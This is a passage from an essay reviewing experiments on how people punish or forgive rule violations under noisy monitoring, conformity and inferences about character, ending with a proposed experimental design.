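*Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, by Ambrus and Greiner, used simpler errors. Its 339 subjects played 50 rounds in groups of three, and in each round they contributed either all 20 of their tokens or none. In the versions with errors, anyone who contributed had a 10 per cent chance of being publicly recorded as not contributing. Those who didn't contribute were always recorded correctly. Each token spent on punishment took away three tokens in some groups (regular punishment) and six in others (strong punishment).

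| | Regular punishment | Strong punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Points after a bad record, without errors | 1.34 | 1.68 |
| Points after a bad record, with errors | 2.24 | 1.67 |
| Share of choices that were contributions, with errors | 48% | 80% |
| Probability that a bad record was true | 0.92 | 0.71 |

(The last row is an original calculation from Ambrus and Greiner's averages.)

With regular punishment, players had little reason to doubt a bad record, since most belonged to people who had kept their tokens. The increase in punishment from 1.34 to 2.24 points was not statistically reliable. Strong punishment is a better test because more people contributed, so more of the bad records were false. Someone who punished in proportion to the probability of guilt would have cut the penalty from 1.68 points to about 1.20, but the average penalty hardly changed. Players may have made some allowance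 for errors at the start, since the average punishment after a bad record in the first round was 1.4 points with errors and 3.0 without, but this comparison rests on a single round.

Punishing despite the doubt raised contributions. With errors, they averaged 16.0 tokens under strong punishment and 4.0 when nobody could punish. Deterrence would explain why players kept punishing, as it does in Green and Porter's cartel. But the punishment used up most of the gain. Players earned 23.5 tokens a round with strong punishment, 22.0 with no punishment and 19.1 with regular punishment.

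In both studies, players could fine others but couldn't stop playing with them, and they couldn't recognise the same person from one round to the next. Estimating someone's character would have helped them little, so these games mostly show how people judge whether a violation happened.

### Giving a partner another chance

People allow for error when the sanction is to stop cooperating. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), had 384 subjects play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which each round had a seven in eight chance of being followed by another. In most versions, the computer reversed one choice in eight. Players knew this but could not see whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

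In the versions where cooperation could be profitable, players cooperated in 63 to 77 per cent of the rounds immediately after a partner's first defection, compared with only 13 to 42 per cent in comparable games without errors. Some of those comparison games came from other experiments with fewer rounds, which may account for part of the gap, but tolerance was just as low in the researchers' own game without errors. In games with errors, 65 per cent of players used strategies that took account of more than the previous round, compared with 28 per cent in games without errors. One common strategy was to retaliate only after two defections in a row. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, lists one successful replication.

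Retaliation for harm can't explain this tolerance, because a defection harms the victim equally whether or not it was an accident. A concern for what people deserve could explain it, but the researchers found in related work that strategic concerns explained leniency better than concern for others did. In the versions where cooperation could benefit the players, the lenient strategies were also among the most successful.

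A finer test would look at when the first defection occurred. Suppose 20 per cent of partners always mean to defect and the rest always mean to cooperate. After a defection in the first round, the probability that the partner is one of the defectors is 0.64. If the partner cooperated in the first round and defected in the second, the two observations cancel out and the probability returns to 0.20. Players who estimate type should therefore be much more tolerant in the second case. Average responses to first defections combine the two cases.

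### When free riding is common

Li, Molleman and van Dolder (2021), in *Do descriptive social norms drive peer punishment?*, tested how punishment depends on what other people do. They recruited 999 Americans online to play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each player got 18 points if both cooperated and 16 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 25 and the cooperator got 9. Players could then spend up to 10 points to punish a partner who had defected, and each point spent took three from the partner.

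Before learning what their partner had done, the participants filled in a table with the number of points they would spend in each of several cases. The cases were the possible levels of cooperation among 50 earlier players in one experiment, and the possible levels of punishment by those players in the other. The earlier players' behavior did not affect anyone's payoffs in the current game.

| | Level of cooperation varied | Level of punishment varied |
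|---|---|---|
| Participants | 498 | 501 |
| Punished at least once | 64% | 55% |
| Of these, punished more as the level rose | 33.7% | 45.5% |
| Punished the same at every level | 30.2% | 32.4% |
| Punished less as the level rose | 19.5% | Almost none |

The people who punished more as cooperation rose increased their spending sharply, from an average of 1.6 points when almost none of the earlier players had cooperated to 6.3 when almost all had. Across everyone in that experiment, though, the average effect was small, and weaker than that of the level of punishment.

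The first experiment can't show whether people were estimating type, because participants didn't know why free riding was common. Participants who punished free riders less when free riding was common may have assumed more conditional cooperators were defecting, while those who punished them more may have assumed there were more committed defectors.

Conformity explains the results of both experiments better than inference about type does. People followed the earlier players' punishments even though these were no evidence about a particular partner's character, since partners had chosen whether to cooperate before this stage. Many spent exactly as much as the earlier players had on average, which Li and colleagues think is a sign of simple copying. They can't rule out that seeing others punish made free riding seem worse. The experiment also gave participants little reason to think about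 type, since they would not play with the same partner again.

Some cooperators punished the same amount at every level, most commonly 8 points. That amount leaves a cooperator and a lone defector with one point each from the round, so those who chose it were probably trying to remove the defector's advantage.

Li and colleagues also used a simulation to test how such habits affect a population. People who punished more when cooperation was common helped to keep it high but did little to start it. People who copied others' punishment could start cooperation, but it could collapse suddenly if they happened to see too few punishers. With both kinds present, cooperation developed quickly and lasted. In groups with many violations, the simulated people punished more mildly out of habit, without calculating a posterior, but this could still keep those groups in the same trap as in Rasmusen's model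 of crime.

### What people infer about character

A more direct approach is to ask punishers what they believe. In *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2016) first put 120 people in groups of three. One person divided $10 with another, and the third could spend up to $5 to punish the divider. Each dollar spent took away 20 per cent of what the divider had kept.

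The divider also made a series of choices, such as whether to keep $10 or give one of the others $20. These choices measured how much the divider valued each of the other people. The punisher guessed the divider's answers and earned 25 cents for every correct guess.

Punishers inferred that a divider who treated the recipient badly would also place little value on the punisher, and these inferences predicted how much they punished. In a second study, some punishers also learned how the divider had treated them, and that information then drove their punishment. Krasnow and colleagues conclude that people punish mistreatment of strangers partly because they take it as a warning about how the same person might treat them.

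This is good evidence that punishers form beliefs about the violator and that these beliefs are connected to the punishment, but it doesn't show that the beliefs caused it. Punishers made their guesses just before choosing a punishment, which may have encouraged them to link the two. They also estimated how much the divider valued them, which may not distinguish a committed defector from a strategic player, since both might value them very little. *The Influence of Social Relationships on Third-Party Punishment* (2026) continues this research by including perceived threat among the possible influences on punishment by bystanders.

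An earlier experiment suggests that people punish defectors they hope to reform and avoid the others. According to Martin and Cushman, *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* (Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues, 2012) reported that people who punished a defector later trusted that person as much as someone who had cooperated all along. People who didn't punish tended to avoid the defector. According to UC Santa Barbara, where some of the researchers worked, participants punished a partner's cheating more when they themselves were vulnerable to further mistreatment, and avoided spending effort on people who were a risk only to others.

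These results favour deterrence as the motive for punishment and an estimate of the violator's type as the basis for avoidance, but neither explains everything. In another experiment, victims and uninvolved observers both frequently paid to punish someone who would never find out. A penalty the violator never notices can't change their behaviour or protect anyone from a bad partner, so retaliation or desert must explain at least some punishment.

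#### Opinions of bad people change faster

Siegel and colleagues (2018) studied how people form beliefs about character. Participants watched two people decide whether to accept money for giving a third person painful electric shocks. One was more willing than the other. According to *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation*, participants were less certain about the more willing person's character and changed their predictions about that person more quickly.

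*Modeling Morality in 3‐D* explains the model that Siegel and colleagues fitted to these predictions. After each choice, the new belief is

old belief + (uncertainty of the old belief × prediction error)

where the prediction error is the difference between what the participant expected and what the person did. The same surprise therefore changes an uncertain belief more than a firm one. The model explained 87 per cent of the variation in participants' predictions in the laboratory and 76 per cent online, and it did better than a model in which people always learn at the same rate.

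People in these experiments seem to treat bad character as something that may change. Committed defectors don't change, so observers who reason like Siegel's participants would be quicker to restore someone's standing than the canal calculations suggest. The researchers measured beliefs, not sanctions, so people may revise their opinion of a violator but continue to punish.

#### The same act by different people

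If people punished only the act, the violator's past wouldn't matter. *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences on blame* compared judgments of a good and a bad person who had made the same choices. People judged the bad person slightly more harshly, though the difference fell just short of statistical reliability in the first study and was reliable only in the second. Character therefore has a small effect on blame.

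It can be much larger when the act might be excusable. In *Moral contamination* (2023), participants read about a person who knocked a child over and broke the child's arm, and they rated how bad that person was.

| Person's past | Did it on purpose | Did it by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely immoral | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Neutral | 5.7 | 2.6 |
| Good | 5.1 | 1.4 |

An accident excused a good or neutral person but made no reliable difference for an extremely immoral one. This is roughly what Bayes' rule predicts if participants doubted that the immoral person's accident was really an accident. But the description said it was, and participants were rating the whole person, so their ratings of the immoral person may reflect what that person had done before.

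The people around us may also affect how sharply we distinguish good from bad character. *Exposure to violence affects the development of moral impressions and trust behavior* (2019) studied incarcerated men. Those with more exposure to violence learned the choices of a good and a bad person as well as the others did, but their impressions of the two differed less. On the canal, stigma also shrinks when committed defectors become very common. The resemblance may be a coincidence, because men with more exposure to violence probably differ from the others in many other ways, and the researchers didn't vary how many bad people there were.

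### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varies the share of committed defectors separately from how often other people defect and also measures both beliefs and sanctions. Researchers could do this using records of past choices. Suppose the records cover people who each played ten prisoner's dilemmas with different partners. Some defected every time, and others defected in one, two or four of the ten games.

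The researchers would create four pools from these records and tell observers what each pool contained. They would then draw a person and a game at random and ask observers what they would do if that person had defected in that game.

| Pool | Share who always defected | How often the others defected | Violation rate | Probability that a defector is someone who always defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
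| A | 20% | 10% | 28% | 0.71 |
| B | 20% | 40% | 52% | 0.38 |
| C | 47% | 10% | 52% | 0.90 |
| D | 33% | 20% | 47% | 0.71 |

Defection is equally common in pools B and C, so people who go by what is common should treat a defector the same way in both, while people who estimate type should be much harsher in C. In pools A and D, people who estimate type should treat a defector the same way, while people who go by what is common should be harsher in A, where defection is rarer. Retaliation, deterrence and desert predict no difference among the pools, because the harm and the temptation are the same in all four.

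Every defection in the records must be deliberate. If the more cooperative people defected only by accident, a defection in pool C would be more likely to be deliberate than one in pool B. People who cared only about desert would then be harsher in C too.

Observers would also state the probability that the person always defected, and earn money for accuracy. Without this, sanctions that don't differ between the pools could mean either that people don't estimate type or that they estimate it badly. Esponda and colleagues found that many people ignore the prior altogether, so observers might base their sanctions on a wrong posterior. Half of the observers should choose a sanction before stating the probability, in case the question makes them think about type.

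To compare sanctions, some observers would set a fine. Others would choose between playing the next game with this person and sitting it out for a fixed payment, which avoids the complication of a random newcomer. Some of the observers who set fines should also expect to play with the person again. This would remove the weakness in Martin and Cushman's comparison and test a prediction in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, a theory of moral judgment, that people focus more on a stranger's character when they expect to meet again.

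The researchers could then draw a second game at random and reveal that the same person had defected in that one too, against somebody else. In pool D, this raises the probability that the person always defects from 0.71 to 0.96. The second defection does the observer no further harm and doesn't make the first one worse, so a harsher response would be hard to explain by retaliation or by desert for the original act. If observers became more confident that the person always defects and excluded them more often, but fined them the same amount, they would be using type mainly to choose partners.

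Each observer should judge all four pools. In Li and colleagues' first experiment, some people punished more as cooperation rose and others punished less, so the average changed little. An experiment that compared only averages could miss a large group of people who estimate the violator's type, because conforming participants could offset their responses.
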